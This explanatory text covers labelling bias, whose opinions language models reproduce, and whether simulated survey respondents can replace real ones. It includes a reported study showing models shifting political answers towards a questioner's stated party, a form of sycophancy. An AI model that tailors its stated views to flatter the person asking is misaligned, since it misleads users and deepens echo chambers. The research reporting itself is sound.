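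*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Sap and co-workers that helps to distinguish labelling problems from a shortage of data. Models trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweets were the same, so at least part of the problem lay in the labels. If accuracy rises when researchers add more of a group's records under the same labelling rules, a shortage of data was probably the cause.

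The Los Angeles study suggests that both causes can be present. The ratio of false anger between the dialects fell from 2.8 to 2.6 with Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini with extra training on oral histories, folk tales and other community writing, so the more varied text may have helped a little. Annotators from outside the community did not see more anger overall than African American annotators did, but their labels, like the models', depended more on swearing, which need not express anger. Only three of the annotators spoke the dialect, so Dorn and colleagues call their labels "silver" rather than gold.

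Sometimes there is no agreed truth to correct towards. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that the odds of labelling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for White ones, although the tweets' features mattered more than who labelled them. Experts disagree too, and in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) their agreement fell from 93 to 60 per cent on texts where language models also disagreed. *The Measurement Revolution?* therefore treats validation labels as the careful application of a stated definition, which other researchers can dispute and improve. Even if a correction makes a model follow that definition, the definition may not suit the question.

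Annotators need enough context to understand the texts they label, but there is some reason to hide the outcome from them. Knowing the dialect helped annotators understand tweets. In the study of remote work, however, a reader seemed to label more of the well-paid jobs as remote when the salaries were visible than when they were hidden, though the evidence for this was only suggestive.

A proxy can misidentify the poorest areas even if every label is accurate. The map of Sri Lanka predicted household assets, which the census records, as a stand-in for poverty. When Algama and colleagues ranked the country's 331 districts by assets, the 25 poorest included only 17 of the 25 that were poorest by consumption. Even a perfect map of assets would miss the other eight, and adding more villages to the training data would not fix this, because households in those districts own more than their spending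 suggests. The government would need consumption data to find them.

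## Whose opinions a language model reproduces

A researcher who asks a language model to label a tweet can compare the label with a human one. A question such as whether a country should admit more immigrants has no correct label, but a model will usually answer it anyway. The model learned from billions of pages that people wrote, but its answers would roughly summarize public opinion only if those pages represented the public and later training left their balance of opinion unchanged.

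### Text counts words

A poll counts each respondent once, but a language model learns by predicting the next word in its training text, so someone who publishes a hundred times as much as a neighbour has roughly a hundred times the influence on the model.

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults. Ten of them publish 100,000 words a year each, 90 publish 1,000 words each, and the other 900 publish nothing. Eight of the ten prolific writers support a new tax, as do 40 per cent of each of the other two groups, so about 40 per cent of the town supports it. But the ten produce 92 per cent of the town's words. If all the writers mention the tax equally often per word, supporters write 77 per cent of the text about it. Kish's formula gives the 100 writers, weighted by word count, an effective sample size of about 12, which does not account for the 900 people who published nothing.

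Most open collections of training text start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive omits pages that require a login, and therefore much of social media. Paris et al. (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that later filtering cannot recover pages the crawler never fetched.

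Developers then remove duplicates and pages they consider undesirable, such as pornography and forums full of hate speech. This makes a model better for most purposes, but it also removes opinions that some people hold. The makers of C4, a popular text collection, filtered it using lists of banned sites and words. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the English part of the resulting collection leans heavily towards Wikipedia articles, patents and American news.

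A growing share of web text is also written partly or wholly by earlier models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. They estimate that 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 12 per cent on the most widely linked sites and 28 per cent on the least linked ones, which include most small-business and personal sites. Some of this text still expresses a person's views in a model's wording, but the rest doesn't record any person's opinion.

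### A few languages supply most of the text

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl's pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column below is the first share divided by the second.

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
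| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

English dominates by volume, but German and Japanese are more over-represented relative to their numbers of speakers. An Arabic speaker has about a twentieth the weight of a German speaker.

It is less clear how much of this imbalance comes from the web and how much from the crawler. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5 per cent of websites in August 2026. *www state of multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts it at 20 per cent of web pages, with Chinese at 19 per cent. One figure is for sites and the other for pages, and the methods behind them differ. If the lower figure is right, English has about its fair share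 of the web, and much of the excess comes from how crawlers select pages. Common Crawl acknowledges that its archive over-represents English, and in December 2024 it began inviting speakers of other languages to suggest pages.

Developers usually increase the imbalance. About 90 per cent of the documents used to train Meta's Llama 2 were in English. Few developers publish such figures, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated them by having open models write 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and identifying the language of each. For Llama 2, their ranking of languages agreed well with the published one. In all the widely used models they examined, the share of English was much higher than in Common Crawl. Even the training text of *MrBERT* (2026), a model built for several dozen mainly European languages, is 67 per cent English.

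### Ratings and written principles

A model trained only on web text continues whatever text it receives. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. In another, developers write principles and use a model to judge answers against them.

Training a model on human ratings or written principles brings in new people's opinions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues note in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) that the raters OpenAI described for an early assistant were mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. Anthropic's raters for a model tested the same year were North Americans who roughly matched the US census demographically. The model's written principles drew on the Universal Declaration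 of Human Rights and encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

A representative panel of raters would not necessarily produce representative opinions in a model, because raters judge which answer is better, and a conservative and a liberal may both choose the more courteous one. The principles used to train the model come from a few people, who were setting out how it should behave rather than describing what any public believes.

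Users' votes are another source of feedback. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from a large public collection linked to Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. English accounted for 76 per cent of the conversations but only 26 per cent of internet users. Chinese accounted for 2 per cent of conversations and 19 per cent of users, and Hindi appeared once.

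### Giving a model an opinion poll

To find out whose views a model's answers resemble, researchers give it multiple-choice questions from a survey of real people. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers take the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and so on and rescale them to add up to 100 per cent. They can then compare this distribution with the answers of any group in the survey.

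Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 demographic groups, using 1,498 questions from Pew's American surveys. They scored each model by how far its answers would have to move along the scale of options to match a group's, with 1 for a perfect match. All 60 groups were closer to the overall American public than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

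The untuned models' opinions were closest to those of moderate, lower-income, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated Americans. For example, OpenAI's untuned davinci model scored 0.80 for similarity to people earning under $30,000 and 0.78 for those earning over $100,000, while the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.69 and 0.71. OpenAI published incomplete descriptions of its models, so other differences between the two may have contributed to this shift. AI21's tuned model behaved much like its untuned ones.

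The tuned model typically put over 99 per cent of the probability on one option, so its lower scores do not simply mean that its opinions were more unusual. Suppose a group splits 70 to 30 on a yes-or-no question. A model that puts 99 per cent on the majority's answer scores 0.71, while one that divides its probability equally scores 0.80, even though it favours neither answer. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 often gave the most common answer among liberals and moderates as if everyone in those groups agreed, for example expressing 99 per cent approval of Joe Biden.

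The model's answers were liberal on many topics but closer to conservatives' on religion, so they did not match any one group throughout. Every model's answers poorly matched those of people over 65, widowed people and people who often attend religious services.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to more than 60 countries, using 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey and one tuned Anthropic model. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Again, the model was much more certain than people were. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.4 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans, 49 per cent of Turks and 83 per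 cent of Russians chose the economy.

Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of tuning on human ratings and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. This finding is hard to compare with the OpenAI result, which concerned groups within one country, but it suggests that tuning does not always move opinions in the same direction.

### Newer models, by country and language

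Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested models up to GPT-5 on 144 questions from 66 countries. They asked each model to give a percentage for every option. GPT-5 had the best average score, 0.86 on the scale that Santurkar and colleagues used, but every model's scores varied considerably between countries. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile, against 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. Its answers did not match those of China's public especially closely, although it comes from a Chinese company and handles Chinese well.

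The amount of text in a language explains only part of this ranking, since Slovakia and Mongolia also scored well. A country can score well simply because its opinions are close to the average. Liu and colleagues calculated an average distribution of human answers for each question, and it was closer to the answers from Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia than DeepSeek-R1's answers were. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as this average did. It matched some rich countries better than the average did, and most countries worse.

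Studies disagree about whether asking a model questions in another language brings its answers closer to those of that language's speakers. Durmus and colleagues found that it did not for Russian, Chinese or Turkish. In Liu and colleagues' tests, asking in Chinese raised the average score for China from 0.81 to 0.84, and asking in German raised Germany's from 0.84 to 0.86. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models in seven languages. Changing the language changed many answers, but no model's answers moved closer to the speakers' answers by more than 0.012 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. One model's answers moved 0.034 further away.

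Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Wedgwood and colleagues recorded one answer per question under each condition, and a single answer cannot match a divided public. If a change of language raised a model's support for something from 60 to 70 per cent, its most likely answer would stay the same, but Liu and colleagues' percentages would show the change. Even so, their gains were only 2 or 3 points, so prompting a model in Chinese does not make its answers representative of Chinese opinion.

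### Political leaning depends on the test

Most tests of tuned models place their answers left of centre. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) confirmed this for six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 1,540 Pew questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans 57 to 63 per cent of the time.

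They then took the 500 questions that divided the parties most and added one sentence in which the person asking claimed a political identity.

| Person asking | Questions on which answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| No identity given | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models treat an unidentified questioner as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. When they asked models to describe the likely questioner, 94 per cent of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. On 30 highly partisan questions, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer as the one the questioner wanted 75 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what causes it. They also note that the models furthest to the left moved furthest right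 when answering a conservative. But those models had further to move, so the same pattern would appear if all the models ended up in a similar place for reasons unrelated to where they started. The table is stronger evidence. Researchers cannot use a score from one prompt to predict what a model will tell users who have mentioned their politics.

The opinions a model reproduces also depend on the kind of question. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models tended to agree more with politicians who were further left. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, in the country's four national languages. In these votes the models were centrist overall, and their choices varied between languages.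 Two models voted No on 83 to 94 per cent of proposals, whether progressive or conservative, so a test made up mostly of progressive proposals would have made them seem conservative.

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a study in which tuning models in English transferred their political leaning to four other languages. Because so many things influence a model's answers, there is little reason to expect them to match any one population. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which models were told to answer as members of particular groups, and the groups they misrepresented varied by model and topic.

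### The order of the options

All these tests assume that a model's choice depends on the content of the options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, challenged this assumption by giving 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. They presented the options in every possible order, or in many orders for long lists, and recorded how often each model chose the option labelled "A". All the models chose it at a rate different from chance, and small models often chose the same letter almost regardless of which option it labelled.

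Averaging over the possible orders of the answer options removes this distortion. If a model picks "A" 90 per cent of the time, whichever answer has that label, each of two options averages 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the untuned models' answers were close to an even split on nearly every question. Real answers vary much more from question to question. Americans divide almost equally between male and female, but most people answer No when asked whether they gave birth in the past year.

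Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concluded that models seem to represent whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. On the score used earlier, a model that splits its answers evenly between two options scores 0.95 for a group divided 55 to 45 and 0.70 for one divided 80 to 20. A coin toss would get the same scores, so the higher one does not show that the first group was better represented in the training text. This casts doubt on the finding that untuned models resemble moderate, lower-income Americans. Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with the options in different orders, but this cannot rule out the explanation, because the models' answers split evenly once the options are shuffled.

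The objection is weaker for tuned models. Their adjusted answers varied more from question to question, and among models with more than 70 billion parameters, tuning tended to bring the answers closer to the census. Labels are also a poor explanation for the results of Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, because the questions and options were identical for every questioner. A fixed preference for "A" could not make the same model's answers agree with Democrats for one questioner and Republicans for another.

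Order and wording can still affect smaller differences. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* reports that a model's answer may change when a question says "disagree or agree" instead of "agree or disagree". Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, still shuffle options that have no natural order, even with models as recent as GPT-5.4, though this precaution does not show how strong the preference for labels now is. A gap as small as the one between the United States and Chile in DeepSeek-R1's scores, less than 0.01, should not be taken seriously unless it remains when the order and wording change.

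### What the default should be

Not all researchers who find that a model's opinions differ from the public's want developers to make them match. Liu and colleagues suggest the average human distribution as an ideal, since no model can match every country at once. That average depends on how countries are weighted. If 30 per cent of people support a policy in a country of 100 million and 70 per cent support it in a country of 1 million, average support is 50 per cent when each country counts equally and just over 30 per cent when each person does.

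Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating their score as a target. A model that perfectly matched a public's opinions would reproduce its racism too. Such a model would also be odd for an individual user to talk to. If 60 per cent of people favour a policy, the model could match them perfectly by arguing for it in six conversations out of ten and against it in the other four, so each user would hear one side, chosen at random.

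A model could instead describe the main views and say roughly how common each is. This suits someone who wants to understand a dispute. The developer must still decide which views to include and how much space to give a view that 2 per cent of people hold. If the model lists views without saying how common they are, a fringe opinion can look as common as a majority one.

The third possibility is to express no opinion. Santurkar and colleagues argue that even a refusal conveys one. Deciding when to refuse also requires a judgement. Durmus and colleagues used a question about whether men make better business executives than women. A model that declines to answer treats the matter as open, which many people would find insulting. Current models differ in how often they decline. When Wedgwood and colleagues tested models without mentioning a country, GPT-5.4 gave a usable answer to nearly every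 question, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hedged or refused on about 15 per cent.

In practice, models often adapt to the person asking, which none of the three proposals recommends. Some users may like this, but Santurkar and colleagues worry that it could deepen polarisation and create echo chambers.

How a model should answer by default depends on what the answers are for. Someone asking a chatbot how to vote is probably better served by a fair account of the arguments than by an imitation of the electorate. A researcher estimating public opinion needs answers that match a population, but can name that population in the prompt. Developers could therefore keep the default neutral and models would still be useful for research, if they can reproduce a group's views when asked.

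## Whether simulated respondents can replace real ones

Researchers can estimate a population's views by having a language model simulate respondents, a method called silicon sampling. They usually start from a survey of real people and turn each respondent's age, sex, education and other traits into a short description, or persona. The model then answers the survey's questions as each persona, and the researchers pool the answers.

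In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) simulated 2,012 Singaporeans from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs conducted mostly through home interviews. Each persona listed 14 traits, such as religion, ethnicity, job and the language spoken at home. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 30 times for each persona, producing 60,360 simulated respondents. Asking a few questions at a time in fresh sessions took about 335 hours to run and cost $604. Asking everything at once took 50 hours and cost $302, and the answers were about as accurate.

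Because the personas copy real respondents, the simulated sample has the right mix of traits if the survey does. Some researchers let a model invent the personas too, which removes this safeguard. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites experiments by Li and co-workers in which simulated opinions tended to differ more from real ones as the model wrote more of each persona.

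### The case for simulation

Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 with GPT-3, a model from 2020. They built personas from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and compared the simulated votes with the votes people reported. According to Ma, Zhang and colleagues in *Tastes without distinction* (2026), the simulated respondents' average probability of voting for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1 per cent, while 40.4 per cent of the real respondents reported voting for him. Tigre and Souto put the correlation between simulated and real votes at 0.90 to 0.94.

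A person's vote is easy to predict when the persona states their party. Among political independents in 2020, the correlation between simulated and actual votes was about 0.02. GPT-3's training text also included years of writing about the 2012 election result.

Hewitt and co-workers simulated experiments instead of polls. In a survey experiment, researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' average answers. GPT-4 simulated 70 experiments whose plans researchers had registered in advance, and its predicted effects had an adjusted correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, according to Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*. Predicting effects may be easier than estimating opinion. If a model makes everyone 10 points too favourable to immigration, the error disappears when the researcher subtracts one group's average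 from the other's. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the predicted effects are the right size, because the correlation would be perfect even if every predicted effect were twice the real one.

Park and colleagues gave the model much more information about each person. They interviewed Americans for two hours each, and the model used the interviews to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, on each person's behalf. They report a "normalized" accuracy of 85 per cent, which is the share of answers the model gets right divided by the share people repeat when they retake the survey. For example, if people repeat 80 per cent of their answers and the model gets 68 per cent right, its normalized accuracy is 85 per cent.

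Dividing a model's accuracy by people's own consistency is fair, since no one should expect a model to predict a person's answers better than that person does. But the score should be compared with a simple baseline. If 60 per cent of people give the most common answer to each question, and people repeat 80 per cent of their own answers, a program that always gives the most common answer would score 75 per cent. A two-hour interview costs more than most surveys, so the method saves money only if researchers can reuse the simulated people many times.

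### Averages

The least demanding test is whether simulated respondents give the right average for a whole population. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer for personas from the same American election survey. Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one. This is a loose standard, since one standard deviation in Singaporeans' views on divorce, for example, is almost 3 points on a ten-point scale.

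In Singapore, GPT-5.4's simulated respondents missed the real averages by about 0.4 standard deviations per question. They were accurate on euthanasia, which real people rated 4.1 on average on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The simulated average was 4.1 or 4.3, depending on how Lam and colleagues asked. The model did badly on whether immigrants fill important jobs. Nearly every simulated respondent agreed, while real Singaporeans averaged 1.24 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree).

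Some of this error comes from asking a model for a single answer, which hides disagreement among people who fit the same persona. Researchers can instead ask for the probability of each answer. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested both approaches with four models and measured how far the results were from the real distribution, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. On American attitudes, the models scored 0.06 to 0.09 with single answers and 0.01 to 0.02 with probabilities.

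Models do better on familiar questions, but researchers have little need to simulate answers they can already look up. Tigre and Souto cite a study by Morris and co-workers in which simulated results came within about 4 points of real ones on a divisive question that pollsters ask often, but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration. Using the European Social Survey, Wang (2026) found in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* that averaging the answers of neighbouring countries recovered a country's level of opinion better than a language model did.

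### Differences between groups

Companies use simulated respondents to find out which customers like a product most, and analysts use them to see where a policy divides people. Chen and colleagues tested simulated respondents on 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They measured the gap between the groups most and least inclined towards one end of the scale. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the typical gap was 2.3 times the real one in the American data and 2.5 times in the international data. The model also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50 per cent of the American comparisons and 72 per cent of the international ones.

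Noise probably explains part of why the gaps between simulated groups are larger than those between real ones. Chen and colleagues calculated the simulated gaps from about 100 respondents per question and the real gaps from the full surveys, and when groups are small, chance pushes the highest and lowest further apart. But noise cannot explain the worst cases, such as the question of whether people should take more responsibility for providing for themselves, where real groups with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points and simulated ones by 74.

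Ma and colleagues found similar exaggeration in musical taste. They used three models to produce 554,940 sets of answers for 9,249 Americans who had taken a survey about the arts in 2012. The simulated people liked more of the 17 kinds of music than the real people did, and their answers exaggerated the real differences in taste by sex and race. Their answers also showed links between taste and social class that belong to an earlier period.

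Accuracy also varies between groups. Lam and colleagues cite a study of Singapore by Tan and co-workers, which found simulation more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. According to Pew Research Center, studies have found that models estimate Republican views less accurately than Democratic ones. Training on more text by Malay or Republican writers might reduce these errors. It would probably help less with political independents, because the traits in an independent's persona do little to predict how that person votes.

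### The spread of answers

Simulated respondents who share a persona disagree with one another far less than real people who fit it. In Singapore, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was on average less than a quarter of the real one. On seven moral questions, including theft, bribery and benefits fraud, practically all 60,360 simulated respondents answered that the act is never justifiable. Real Singaporeans averaged 2.5 out of 10 on benefits fraud, so some of them think it can be justified, but a researcher could not use the simulated sample to find out who they are. The simulated disagreement was most realistic on homosexuality, where the spread of answers was about two-thirds of the real one.

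Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) warned that models which replace human participants can misportray identity groups and flatten them, making them look more uniform than they are. According to Kumagae and Kaneko, Wang's team found that raising GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, did not make its written answers as varied as those of real participants.

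A model that understates how much people within a group differ can also exaggerate how much of the variation in answers group membership explains. Suppose two equally large groups average 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, and the variance within each group is 9. The variance between the groups is 1, so group membership explains 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent, of the variation in answers. If a model gets both averages right but reduces the variance within each group to 0.5, membership explains 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67 per cent. Chen and colleagues found that political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in opinions about gender roles among real Americans and 60 to 69 per cent among simulated ones.

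Conventional statistical models can also understate how much opinions vary. Ku and colleagues compared three language models with a random forest, a conventional model that averages many decision trees, on a survey of Taiwanese voters. The random forest's predictions had 72 per cent of the real standard deviation, and the language models' had 67 to 85 per cent. The language models' figures are much better than those from Singapore, but Ku and colleagues had put the overall distribution of real answers to each question in the prompt, information that a researcher who skipped the survey would not have.

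### Links between answers

Many surveys are more about which opinions and traits go together than about how common an opinion is. Bisbee and colleagues estimated how people's feelings towards various groups varied with their traits, using real answers and then simulated ones. According to Tigre and Souto, 48 per cent of the estimated relations differed significantly between the two, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. A researcher using the simulated answers could conclude that older people feel more warmly towards a group than younger people do, when they actually feel less warmly.

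Asking each question in a fresh session makes this problem worse, because only the persona then connects one answer with another. Suppose half of the people with a given persona support both a new tax and a cap on rents, and the other half oppose both. If a model answers each question separately with the right probability, a quarter of the simulated people will support both measures, a quarter will oppose both, and half will support only one. Support for each measure is still correct at 50 per cent, but half the simulated people hold a combination of views that no real person with that persona holds.

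Lam and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of questions was related in the real and simulated data, then correlated the two sets of results. For opinions on immigration, the correlation was 0.28 when the model answered in separate sessions and 0.42 when it answered everything at once. For moral questions, it was 0.57 and 0.69. Random resamples of the real data scored above 0.99. Answering everything at once could also make opinions too strongly related. The association between accepting casual sex and accepting sex outside marriage was 0.40 among real people and 0.88 among simulated ones.

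### Whole respondents

Kumagae and Kaneko developed a stricter test in October 2026 that compares people's complete sets of answers. They define the distance between two respondents as the average difference between their answers across all questions. For each real person, they find the nearest simulated person and the nearest other real person. In a survey of ten yes-or-no questions, for example, someone might differ from the nearest real person on two questions and from the nearest simulated one on three. The respondent coverage gap compares these distances across the sample:

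respondent coverage gap = *d*(real to nearest simulated) / *d*(real to nearest other real)

Each *d* is the 95th percentile of the distances, so the measure focuses on people who are hard to match. A gap of 1 means the simulated sample covers the real people as well as another sample of real people would. A gap of 1.3 means the distance is 30 per cent longer than it would be for another real sample.

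One study used 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey (2,594 people) and the 2024 election study (5,453 people). It sorted respondents into hundreds of overlapping groups, such as women in their thirties, using up to eight traits, and simulated 100 people for each group. Six language models answered the questions one at a time, with up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt.

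For comparison, the researchers also generated respondents without a language model. The simplest method drew each answer at random from the proportions in the real group and ignored any links between questions. A Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model, used the same proportions but also imitated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related.

| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | Election study |
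|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Six language models, proportions corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models did worse than drawing each answer separately, which produces simulated people with no coherent outlook. Much of the error came from the models getting the proportions of answers to individual questions wrong. When Kumagae and Kaneko altered the simulated answers to match the real proportions, every model did better than separate draws. The relationships between the models' answers therefore somewhat resemble those between real people's answers, but less closely than the copula's do.

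An existing check on the links between questions did not detect this failure. It compares how groups' average answers rise and fall together, so shuffling answers among the people in a group doesn't change the score. On the World Values Survey, the separately drawn answers scored 0.994, where the best attainable score was 0.995.

The comparison favours the copula, because the researchers fitted it to the same groups of people they judged it on. They repeated the test in the larger groups with the copula fitted to 100 other real people, and it still did better than the language models. Its gap was 1.09 on the World Values Survey and 1.11 on the election study, against at least 1.19 and 1.27 for the language models. The result shows that an old statistical method with 100 real respondents is better than a language model with none. But the copula needs real people's answers to the questions,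 so it does not help a researcher who cannot interview anyone.

The main runs also used small models at their lowest reasoning settings, which limit how much a model works through a question before answering. In tests on fewer groups, more reasoning lowered OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano's gap on the election study from 1.39 to 1.25. The full GPT-5.4 scored 1.26 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.25, both just below separate draws (1.27) but far above the copula (1.09). On the World Values Survey, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than the smaller Gemini model. Including all of a simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt improved every small model's results, with the best reaching 1.11 on the World Values Survey and 1.16 on the election study.

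Nobody combined these improvements. The larger models ran with minimal reasoning and only three earlier answers, and they were no longer the strongest available by the end of 2026. A better setup might therefore come closer to the copula. One sign that it might not is that the larger models' simulated people lay unusually close to some real person. They were plausible but too typical, and less typical real people had no counterpart.

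Simulating more people reduces the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people per group, three small models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey. Kumagae and Kaneko estimate that reducing the gap to 1 would take at least half a million per group.

### Predicting one person's answers

Describing a population does not require predicting each person's answer, but personalising a service or filling in a missing answer does. Chen and colleagues compared their models with a lookup table, built from real respondents outside the test, that gives the most common answer among people with similar traits. On the General Social Survey, the table was right 58.9 per cent of the time and the best model did equally well. On the World Values Survey, which has many ten-point scales, the table was right about 39 per cent of the time and the models between 17 and 28 per cent. Giving partial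 credit for near misses did not put the models ahead.

Traits such as age and education may contain too little information to predict people's answers well. In Taiwan, always guessing the most common answer was right 46.6 per cent of the time, and a statistical model given only people's demographic traits was right 47.0 per cent of the time. Ku and colleagues therefore also gave the language models each person's answers to 28 questions and had them predict 14 others. The best model was right 52 per cent of the time. A random forest trained on about 960 other Taiwanese respondents reached 58 per cent.

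The language models did as well as the random forest at predicting which party voters thought would best improve welfare, a question where a voter's party usually determines the answer. They did worst on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, scoring 23 per cent against the random forest's 56. Ku and colleagues suspected that safety training made the models avoid a sensitive subject, but removing that training improved one model's results and worsened another's.

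Even a great deal of personal information may not be enough to simulate someone's answers. Tigre and Souto cite a study by Peng and co-workers of "digital twins", which were given at least 500 of each person's earlier answers. The correlation between the twins' new answers and the real ones was only 0.20. This is compatible with the high accuracy of Park's interview-based agents, because a model can get many answers right when most people give the same ones, yet fail to predict who will answer differently.

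### Combining simulated and real answers

Tigre and Souto distinguish errors in who a simulated sample represents from errors in the answers it gives. Weighting can correct the mix of people. But if the model overstates young customers' interest in a product, correcting that requires answers from real customers.

Adding simulated people to a real sample without adjustment can bias an estimate while making it look more precise. If a researcher adds 1,000 simulated answers that are 10 points too high to 100 real ones, the combined average will be about 9 points too high, while the apparent margin of error shrinks from 10 points to 3. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) studies how many simulated answers a researcher can add, and how much weight each can have, while keeping the margin of error valid.

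A safer approach is prediction-powered inference, which uses *n* real interviews as a validation sample. The model predicts the answers of both the people interviewed and a much larger group from the same population. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) describes a version called the mixed subjects design, in which human answers remain the standard.

The saving depends on the correlation *r* between people's real answers and the model's answers for the same people. With the best weighting and unlimited simulated answers,

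variance of the corrected average = (1 − *r*²) × σ² / *n*

where σ² is the variance of the real answers. The *n* interviews are therefore worth *n*/(1 − *r*²). At the digital twins' correlation of 0.2, 1,000 interviews would be worth about 1,040. At 0.5 they would be worth about 1,330, and doubling their value would take a correlation of 0.71. Getting the population average right does not help here, because the correction removes an error that is the same for everyone. The model has to predict how people differ from one another, which is what it does worst.

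The gains measured so far are modest. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) tested two kinds of predictive model on averages from the National Health Interview Survey in the United States. One raised the effective sample size by 12 per cent and the other by 10 per cent. Gains were usually smaller for estimates of how answers depend on people's traits. An extra 10 per cent is useful in a survey of tens of thousands of people, but it would not replace the fieldwork.

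Researchers may save more by choosing which questions need more human answers. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) considers a company that asks people whether they would pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte and whether governments should ban gas stoves. A model might capture differences between people well on the first question and badly on the second, in which case the company should collect more human answers to the second. But the company must divide its budget before it has any human answers to compare with the model's.

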